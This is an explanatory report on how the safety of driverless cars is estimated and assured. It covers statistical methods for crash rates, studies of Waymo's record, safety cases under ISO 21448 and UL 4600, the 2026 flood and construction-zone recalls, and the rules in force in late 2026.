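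Critics have also questioned RAND's calculations. The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is right, but it raises the result by only 6%, from 275 million to 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which RAND calculated with the binomial distribution. The figures in the billions do rely on the normal distribution, but the error is small because the expected number of deaths at those distances is above 40.

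### What a software update does to the mileage

A more serious problem is that the bound assumes the driving software doesn't change. If a company releases new software every six weeks and drives 4 million miles a week, each version covers 24 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the 95% limit is 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. To count earlier miles, the company has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one in every respect that matters. After Waymo's August 2025 release, cars began to drive past school buses for a new reason, which shows that a new version can be less safe in some respects.

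Discarding all earlier evidence would be too harsh, though. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, one contributor argues for asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had, since nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions. Bayes' rule does this. Suppose design reviews and tests justify 90% confidence that the new version has a tenth of the human death rate, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, confidence in the better case rises to

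0.9 × e^(−0.109) / (0.9 × e^(−0.109) + 0.1 × e^(−2.18)) ≈ 98.6%

That is much shorter than 275 million miles, but the result depends on the initial 90%, which has to be justified, and on how unsafe the system is assumed to be in the bad case. If the bad case is only slightly worse than human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, confidence reaches 96.4%. Popov and colleagues point to a conservative form of this reasoning, which simplifies the initial assumptions without overestimating safety.

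### Adding up risk over conditions

A death rate per mile is an average over everything the car encounters. If wᵢ is the share of driving in condition i and rᵢ is the rate of harm in that condition, the total rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

If a car does 5% of its driving in rain, and its rate of harm in rain is 20 times the dry rate, then rain accounts for 51% of the total risk. With the dry rate set to 1, dry roads contribute 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and rain contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1.

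This makes the result very sensitive to where and when the fleet drives. If test drivers avoid bad weather and do only 1% of their miles in rain, they measure a total of 1.19 instead of 1.95. If the company expands to a city where 15% of driving is in rain, the total almost doubles to 3.85, even though the car hasn't changed.

A long death-free record is also much weaker evidence about driving in rain than about driving in general. Only about 14 million of 275 million miles would be in rain. With no deaths in those miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate in rain is about 22 per 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore meet Kalra and Paddock's test for matching the human average while its death rate in rain might be up to 20 times that average.

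The risk depends on the traffic situation as well as the weather. Popov and colleagues, at City St George's in London and Intel, model a drive as a series of random moves between eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. In the braking states, the car can briefly overlook the hazard, and reacting late can cause an accident. They class accidents as serious at high speed and minor at low speed.

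In the first analysis, the car had a perfect planner, but its perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 in every braking state. After 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1%, and that of a minor one 0.12%. In the second analysis, perception failed in only one braking state at a time. At high speed, the same failure rate raised the accident risk more between intersections than at them, while at low speed the reverse was true. A likely reason is that cars entered some braking states more often than others. In the recordings, cars went from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice at intersections.

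A developer who measured a single miss rate for the whole trip would not know which of these states to improve first. Popov and colleagues would start with fast driving between intersections. They base this order on one set of recordings from multi-lane roads at speeds up to 80 km/h, so a robotaxi company in a dense city might get a different order.

Their model was even more sensitive to the planner. With perfect perception and the higher of two assumed planner failure rates, the probability of an accident over the same period exceeded 3%, including 1.2% for serious accidents. They had no data for several of these parameters and varied them instead, so the model is better for finding which parameters matter than for predicting a crash rate. They say the results compare unfavourably with human drivers, but that seems to hold only if "serious" means fatal. A 1.2% probability over 9,100 hours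 at 60 km/h is one serious accident in about 45 million kilometres, while by their figures human drivers go several million kilometres between injuries.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

All these sums leave out conditions that nobody has identified. Good-Turing estimation, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives the probability that the next event will be of a new kind:

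P(new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose a fleet records ten surprising encounters. Four involve a mattress on the road and three a cyclist going the wrong way, while a loose horse, a pickup towed backwards and a patch of wet concrete occur once each. Three of the ten events are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 30%. This is because if we set aside each event in turn and look for another of its kind among the other nine, we find none in three cases out of ten.

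With 1,000 encounters and 30 singletons, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 3%. If the fleet has one surprising encounter every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 33,000 miles. This estimate improves on a list of known triggering conditions because it quantifies area 3. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are, and a single deadly kind may matter more than ten harmless ones.

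Heavy tails limit how quickly a fleet can reduce the risk more than they affect the accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate. A distribution has a heavy tail here if very many rare kinds of encounter together make up a noticeable share of all encounters. Suppose there are 10,000 such kinds, each with a probability of one in a million per encounter, so that together they make up 1% of encounters. After 1,000 encounters, the probability that the next one is a new kind from this group is about 1%, and the Good-Turing estimate is correct on average. After 100,000 encounters, that probability is still 0.9%. Fixing each kind after its first appearance therefore barely reduces the risk from this group, even after a hundred times as much driving.

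The estimate also depends on how analysts sort the events. If they file the pickup under "towed vehicles" with five others, it is no longer a singleton. Clustering causes a similar error. An unexpected flood that 50 cars encounter in one night is closer to one event than to 50, but a simple count records it 50 times and so excludes it from the singletons. The formula also assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones. A new city, a new type of scooter or a software update that changes which events are unexpected for the car breaks this assumption, and analysts then have to restart the count, at least in part.

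### Fewer miles through importance sampling

In a simulation, developers can make dangerous situations more frequent and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. Each simulated crash counts with the weight

weight = real probability of the situation / its probability in the simulation

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of 10,000 encounters, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases. The true rate of these crashes is then one in a million encounters, and ordinary simulation would need 100 million encounters to produce 100 of them. If the developer makes half of all simulated encounters sharp cut-ins, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. The developer then weights each crash by the real share of sharp cut-ins divided by the simulated share, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, again one in a million, with a 5,000th as many runs.

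But the method speeds up testing only for the situations that the developer chose. If the same car also crashes every time it meets a pickup being towed backwards, which happens once in a million encounters, its true crash rate doubles. The 20,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including such a pickup, so the estimate will almost certainly miss half the risk, even though its calculated error is only about 10%. If the pickup does appear, the estimate rises a hundredfold. Importance sampling therefore looks more precise than it is when there is a heavy tail of unknown situations.

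The risk estimate is easier to update for some changes in traffic than for others. If sharp cut-ins become twice as common, the developer can double their weights without running a new simulation. But if drivers start cutting in differently, for instance because they have learned that robotaxis always yield, the developer needs new data.

*TeraSim* (2025) estimates a crash rate from simulated traffic. In about 6,000 episodes, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times the human rate. The planner had perfect information about its surroundings, so the figure covers only planning, not perception problems such as missed pedestrians or fog. Crash rates are also easier to estimate for a weak planner, because it crashes often. A driver as good as a human would crash about once in 540,000 miles, by the paper's figure,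 so an ordinary simulation would have to cover 54 million miles to collect 100 crashes.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value methods use close calls to estimate the frequency of crashes. For each encounter, engineers record the smallest time to collision, which is how long it would take two road users to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. They fit a curve to the smallest values and extend it to zero, which is a crash. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

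P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Y is how far an encounter falls below a chosen threshold, which here is one second. σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). This table shows two curves for 100,000 invented encounters.

| Smallest time to collision | Encounters if ξ = 0 | Encounters if ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 s | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Below 0.8 s | 100 | 100 |
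| Below 0.6 s | 10 | 15 |
| Zero (crash) | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With the thin tail, the fleet could estimate after only 100,000 encounters that it would have one crash in 10 million. With the slightly heavier tail, crashes are 25 times as frequent. The only visible difference in the data is 10 very close calls versus 15, which could easily be due to chance. Extrapolating further saves more driving but makes the estimate less reliable.

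It also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible when a car follows too closely, but not when it never detects an obstacle. In that case the car doesn't brake at all, so near misses in which it did detect the obstacle provide little information about the crash. If the software completely misses an obstacle in one encounter in a million and the car crashes each time, this adds 0.1 crashes per 100,000 encounters. That is ten times the thin-tail estimate, but a sample of 100,000 encounters would probably include no example. New roads or software can change both σ and ξ, so engineers have to fit the curve again.

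### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Once a fleet is on the road, researchers can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Nearly all the evidence is about Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data.

| Comparison | Authors' employers | Driverless miles | Main result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Waymo | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported and 80% fewer injury crashes |
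| Insurance claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police |

The 56.7-million-mile study, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, is the largest of these to have passed peer review. Waymo also reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections in this study. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the reductions in the insurance study were still 86% and 90% compared with the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

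*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides the most independent check, although it is a preprint not yet published in a journal. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. They therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They reduced 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 to 736 real crashes on public roads, and judged that 22% of these would have led to a call.

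Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Treating the 64 crashes as a random count gives a 95% interval of about 49 to 82 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 76%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors of judgement or errors in the human data.

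The results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates lower than those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, as Collision Repair Mag notes. At the average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance. The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco, however, suggests that the 68% figure isn't a fixed property of the car and may not hold in the next city.

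### What critics object to

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The sorting involved judgement, but only large errors would reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so the researchers would have had to reject 139 by mistake for the rates to be equal. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test and classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, to about 79, the reduction would still be 61%.

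The mileage figures come from Waymo, even in the IIHS study. Waymo would have had to overstate them threefold to hide a crash rate similar to that of human drivers, which seems very unlikely, but an outside audit would be stronger evidence.

The human benchmark is a weaker point because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. IIHS's president cites these failings to explain the result. A car can be much safer than the human average and still worse than a sober, attentive driver in some situations. Teoh and colleagues excluded motorways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate, but could not match for time of day or vehicle type.

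Empty cars also distort comparisons of injuries. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, which leaves fewer people to get hurt. Among crashes serious enough for his comparison, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of driverless crashes and 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injury rates. They affect IIHS's finding of 81% fewer injury crashes per mile more than its finding of 68% fewer crashes overall. The public benefits from fewer injuries either way, but injuries avoided because seats were empty aren't evidence of better driving.

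Jang's method doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company that reports to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types, so it can't show how often a fleet crashes. In rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is 1. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, which counts against the explanation that the ratio is low because automated cars brake abruptly and cause others to run into them.

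### What an average says about rare situations

Newer figures from Waymo cover all its driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 actual crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

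For a single city, the same measure can provide almost no evidence. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles, and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance, or e^(−1.2), of also having none. Waymo's reductions there in airbag crashes (94%) and injury crashes (86%) are better evidence because those crashes are more common.

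A rare situation can have almost no effect on a fleet's average crash rate, even if the car handles it badly. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves some unusual scene, and the car crashes there at 100 times the average human rate. In IIHS's 50 million miles, the fleet would have driven 500 such miles, with an expected 0.2 crashes and an 82% chance of none. On average, the scene would add only 0.3% to the fleet's crash rate.

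Dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody doesn't enter the crash rate. When a Waymo drove past a school bus and no child was in its way, the miles counted as safe.

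## How release is decided and the fleet monitored afterwards

Developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They need this argument because neither a low crash rate nor a large number of passed tests is enough on its own to show that a car is safe to release. Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers this step and ends with a recommendation on release.

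### A small safety case

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to argue that its cars are unlikely enough to drive into deep water. Its acceptance criterion is at most one such event every two years. Without precautions, the fleet would encounter impassable water 100 times a year. These numbers are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weather controls keep cars away from 90% of these floods | Past weather alerts compared with flood reports | The alert has to come before the water |
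| 2. A car that still meets deep water stops in 98% of cases | Track tests and recordings of flooded roads | Few recordings of real floods |
| 3. Stopping there is acceptably safe | Analysis of rear-end crashes and rising water | The water may rise around the car |
| 4. Kinds of flood that nobody has considered add little risk | Miles driven without a surprise | Rare kinds may not have occurred yet |

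The first two claims give 100 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2 events a year, which is below the limit of 0.5. Claim 1 is the weakest part of the argument, because the company doesn't control when alerts arrive. If the controls keep cars away from only half the floods, the result is one event a year, twice the limit.

Claims 1 and 2 can also fail together. The ten floods a year that get past the weather controls are probably the sudden ones, which may also be the hardest to detect. If the cars stop in only 80% of those, a car will drive into water twice a year. The company therefore has to test claim 2 in sudden floods rather than in floods generally. It needs 149 independent encounters without a failure to support the 98% figure under the zero-failure bound, which is more than the whole fleet would meet in a year.

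People who want to release a product can also write a safety case that merely confirms what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that those involved in its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. A company whose automated vehicles have driven millions of miles without a crash could easily make the same mistake.

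### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

In 2020 the US standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, which applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It concentrates on the safety case, whereas ISO 21448 mainly organises the engineering work. UL 4600 lists many topics and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, including maintenance, updates and the behaviour of people around the vehicle. It also requires an independent assessment, which gives some protection against a safety case written on the assumption that the system is already safe, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular road tests.

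UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

The company could check claim 1 by counting how often a car reaches deep water before the weather controls close the road, and claim 2 by counting how often a car then fails to stop. Suppose cars meet deep water ten times and fail to stop twice. If the true failure rate were 2%, two or more failures would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the company should stop relying on the claim. One failure would be much weaker evidence, because at least one would happen by chance 18% of the time.

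An indicator can reveal a problem years before the crash rate does, because missed stops are much more common than drownings. But engineers can attach an indicator only to a written claim, which makes Claim 4 the hardest to monitor. One option is to use the Good-Turing estimate to track the share of surprising encounters that are the first of their kind.

### The operation phase in ISO 21448

ISO added Clause 13 in 2022 to cover the period after release. It has sections on what to observe and on a process for evaluating and resolving issues.

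The assumptions in the safety case are a good starting point for monitoring. In the flood example, these include the timing of alerts and the number of floods. Developers also need to watch for changes outside the car, such as a new traffic rule or a new type of scooter, and for misuse they did not expect. Incidents involving other companies' cars are also useful if those cars have similar sensors.

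When something happens, a sensible process has five steps:

1. Limit the danger at once, for example by closing a road to the fleet.
2. Reconstruct the event from the car's recordings and find the functional insufficiency and the triggering condition.
3. Describe the wider group of scenarios in which the same thing could happen.
4. Estimate how often these scenarios occur and how much harm they could do, then compare the risk with the acceptance criterion.
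5. Change the system or its permitted conditions, test the change, and add the scenarios to the tests for every later release.

An unknown hazardous scenario becomes known in steps 2 and 3, and step 3 determines how much the company learns. Suppose a car drives into water from a burst main. If engineers record this as "burst main on Elm Street", they learn about only one street. If they record it as "deep water without a weather warning", the description also covers a blocked drain and a river that rises after rain upstream. "Poor road surface" would be too broad to design a test for.

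### The flooded-road recall

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the San Antonio flood of 20 April 2026. According to the company's defect report to NHTSA, a Waymo car had "detected potentially untraversable flood water" and then continued at reduced speed. This makes it less likely that the software mistook the flood for an ordinary wet road. The main weakness was probably how it responded to water that might be too deep to cross.

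Waymo's interim remedy, the tighter weather controls and map changes, kept all 3,791 vehicles off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. In terms of the example, Waymo had strengthened claim 1 but not yet repaired claim 2.

A storm in Atlanta that May showed how this can fail. One Waymo car needed recovery, a handful of others got stuck for a while, and the company suspended its service in the city. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the flooding had started before a flash flood advisory went out. Waymo also uses inputs other than such alerts, but they evidently didn't keep its cars out of the water either.

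One passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, said her car got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded street at normal speed. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge, in the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane got through.

If her account is right, the second case differs from San Antonio because the car apparently didn't detect the water in time to slow down, so a better rule for deep water would not help. The church car park also illustrates how a car can enter a hazard while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

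Waymo's defect report concerns "higher speed roadways", so the recall may not cover city streets and car parks, though flooding can endanger passengers there too. Waymo also didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods that occur without bad weather, such as those from a burst water main, which weather controls can't predict.

NHTSA required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. No amendment was publicly known by late November 2026, seven months after the flood. The delay is understandable, since cameras and lidar can't easily measure the depth of murky water. A car that stopped for all water of unknown depth would be safer in floods but would also stop for many puddles.

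### The construction-zone recall

Waymo finished a software remedy for its cars entering closed freeway construction zones, but similar events followed. The first part of this timeline comes from the 2 July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
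| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | | Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | | Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
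| 19 November | | Waymo filed a new recall |

The April response dealt with planned closures, which a company can learn about in advance. Waymo attributed the May events instead to its software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. In ISO's terms, the first is a planning weakness and the second is a perception weakness. If engineers had described the April events as "construction zones missing from our information", they would not have looked for a car that steers between cones to avoid another hazard.

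The June software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. This last change is the most robust, because it reduces the danger to workers even when the detection is uncertain. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and enabled more remote assistance there.

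The autumn incidents became public through a second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. In another November incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers present. It noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the US. It was still working on the new remedy when it announced the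 recall.

The dates don't prove that the June remedy had no effect. Waymo resumed freeway driving 98 days before 1 October. If there were no incidents in that time, the 95% upper limit on their rate was about one a month. The rate in October and early November was more than six a month, so something would have had to change, such as the software, the amount of freeway driving or the number of construction zones. Alternatively, incidents may have happened in the summer but been left out of the published count. To tell these explanations apart, regulators need the full count and the number of construction zones the cars passed.

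In both recalls, Waymo first restricted where the cars drove, which is easier to enforce for freeways than for streets that might flood.

### What field monitoring misses

A fleet records far more driving than people can review. Suppose cars drive 4 million miles a week and enter a closed lane once every million miles, or four times a week. If staff review a random 0.1% of the driving, they will see one such event about every five years on average. Companies therefore use automatic triggers, such as hard braking, to select recordings for review.

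These triggers work badly when a car doesn't detect its own mistake. A car that misses a closure sign may drive through an empty construction zone without braking hard or asking for help, so the trip can look ordinary. A company can find such cases by later comparing its cars' routes with road authorities' closure records.

Near misses are hard to collect for the same reason. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way may prevent a crash that the car's software never predicted. Setting the triggers to pick up every close pass would produce thousands of recordings of harmless events, and someone would have to judge each one.

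Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many events both have missed. Suppose a company's triggers find 40 closed-lane events, reports from police and passengers reveal 10, and four events appear in both. The outside reports suggest that the triggers find four events in ten, so the total is about

40 × 10 / 4 = 100

The two sources together found 46 events, which leaves about 54 that both missed. This calculation, which biologists also use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assumes that the sources are independent. If both tend to find conspicuous events, the true number missed is higher.

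Poor labels cause further losses, as in Tesla's count of crashes with Full Self-Driving. In the school-bus case, which NHTSA is now examining in a recall query, school districts supplied evidence that didn't depend on Waymo's own triggers.

Software updates can also introduce behaviour for which no trigger exists. Companies can limit the danger by giving a new version to a small part of the fleet first. But if 5% of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week gets the update, those cars cover only 200,000 miles a week. A new behaviour that occurs once in 1.2 million miles, about the rate of Waymo's school-bus citations in autumn 2025, would appear once every six weeks on average. The company would need about 18 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

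Few companies would wait that long for every update. A quicker method is to test each new version before release on thousands of recorded or simulated encounters with school buses, floods and construction zones. These tests can reveal within hours that the new version responds differently to a known scenario, although a staged release is still useful for scenarios missing from the collection.

### What the law requires in late 2026

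In late June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems that require a safety case. The draft described this as claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft also required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences in service and to fit equipment that records safety-relevant data. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system.

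The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach suits SOTIF because no fixed set of tests can cover unknown scenarios. It also makes the result depend heavily on how competent and sceptical the assessors are.

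The forum prepared the rules in two legal forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Japan and the UK. It can take effect only after a six-month objection period, so it could not bind anyone before late December 2026. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement, whose parties include the US and China. A country that votes for it must consider adopting it into national law but doesn't have to adopt it.

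In the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 requires makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system and to report on safety in service. As adopted in 2022, it covered only small series (for passenger cars, up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year). Member states still decide where these vehicles may operate.

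China's version of ISO 21448, GB/T 43267-2023, is a recommended national standard (GB/T) rather than a mandatory one (GB). In November 2023, four ministries started a pilot programme for levels 3 and 4, in which selected makers apply for approval of particular vehicles and then test them on designated roads. The first two level 3 models received approval in December 2025. In September 2025, the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for level 2 systems, which is planned to take effect in 2027.

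The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which tests whether an automated driving system drives competently. If a manufacturer determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days, and it must repair the defect free of charge. Waymo decided on the construction-zone recall on 8 June and reported it on 12 June, according to NHTSA. The agency can also investigate and order a recall itself.

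Since 2021, a NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but it doesn't cover a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. States can use their own permits to act before a crash. California's freeway ban took effect while Waymo was still preparing its federal recall, and the DMV will lift it only after the company shows that its corrections work. When a hazard has not yet injured anyone, this kind of state action is faster than a federal investigation, but it applies in only one state.

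### Where ISO 21448 is binding

ISO 21448 has no legal force by itself. ISO describes it as "a general argument framework and guidance on measures" for achieving SOTIF. A company that claims to conform to the standard has to follow its normative clauses, but making that claim is voluntary. UL 4600 is also voluntary.

A contract can make ISO 21448 binding, for example when a car maker requires a camera supplier to follow it and document the camera's known limits. A law can also require conformity, but laws often refer to the standard in a weaker way. The UN's older rules for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, require the system's assessors to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448. The maker can use another method, but it will have to convince an assessor who knows the ISO method.

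The standard can also be used in court after a crash as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done. A manufacturer that ignored it would have to explain why. But following every clause wouldn't prove that the car was safe, because the manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criterion and the standard doesn't specify how many deaths or injuries are too many.
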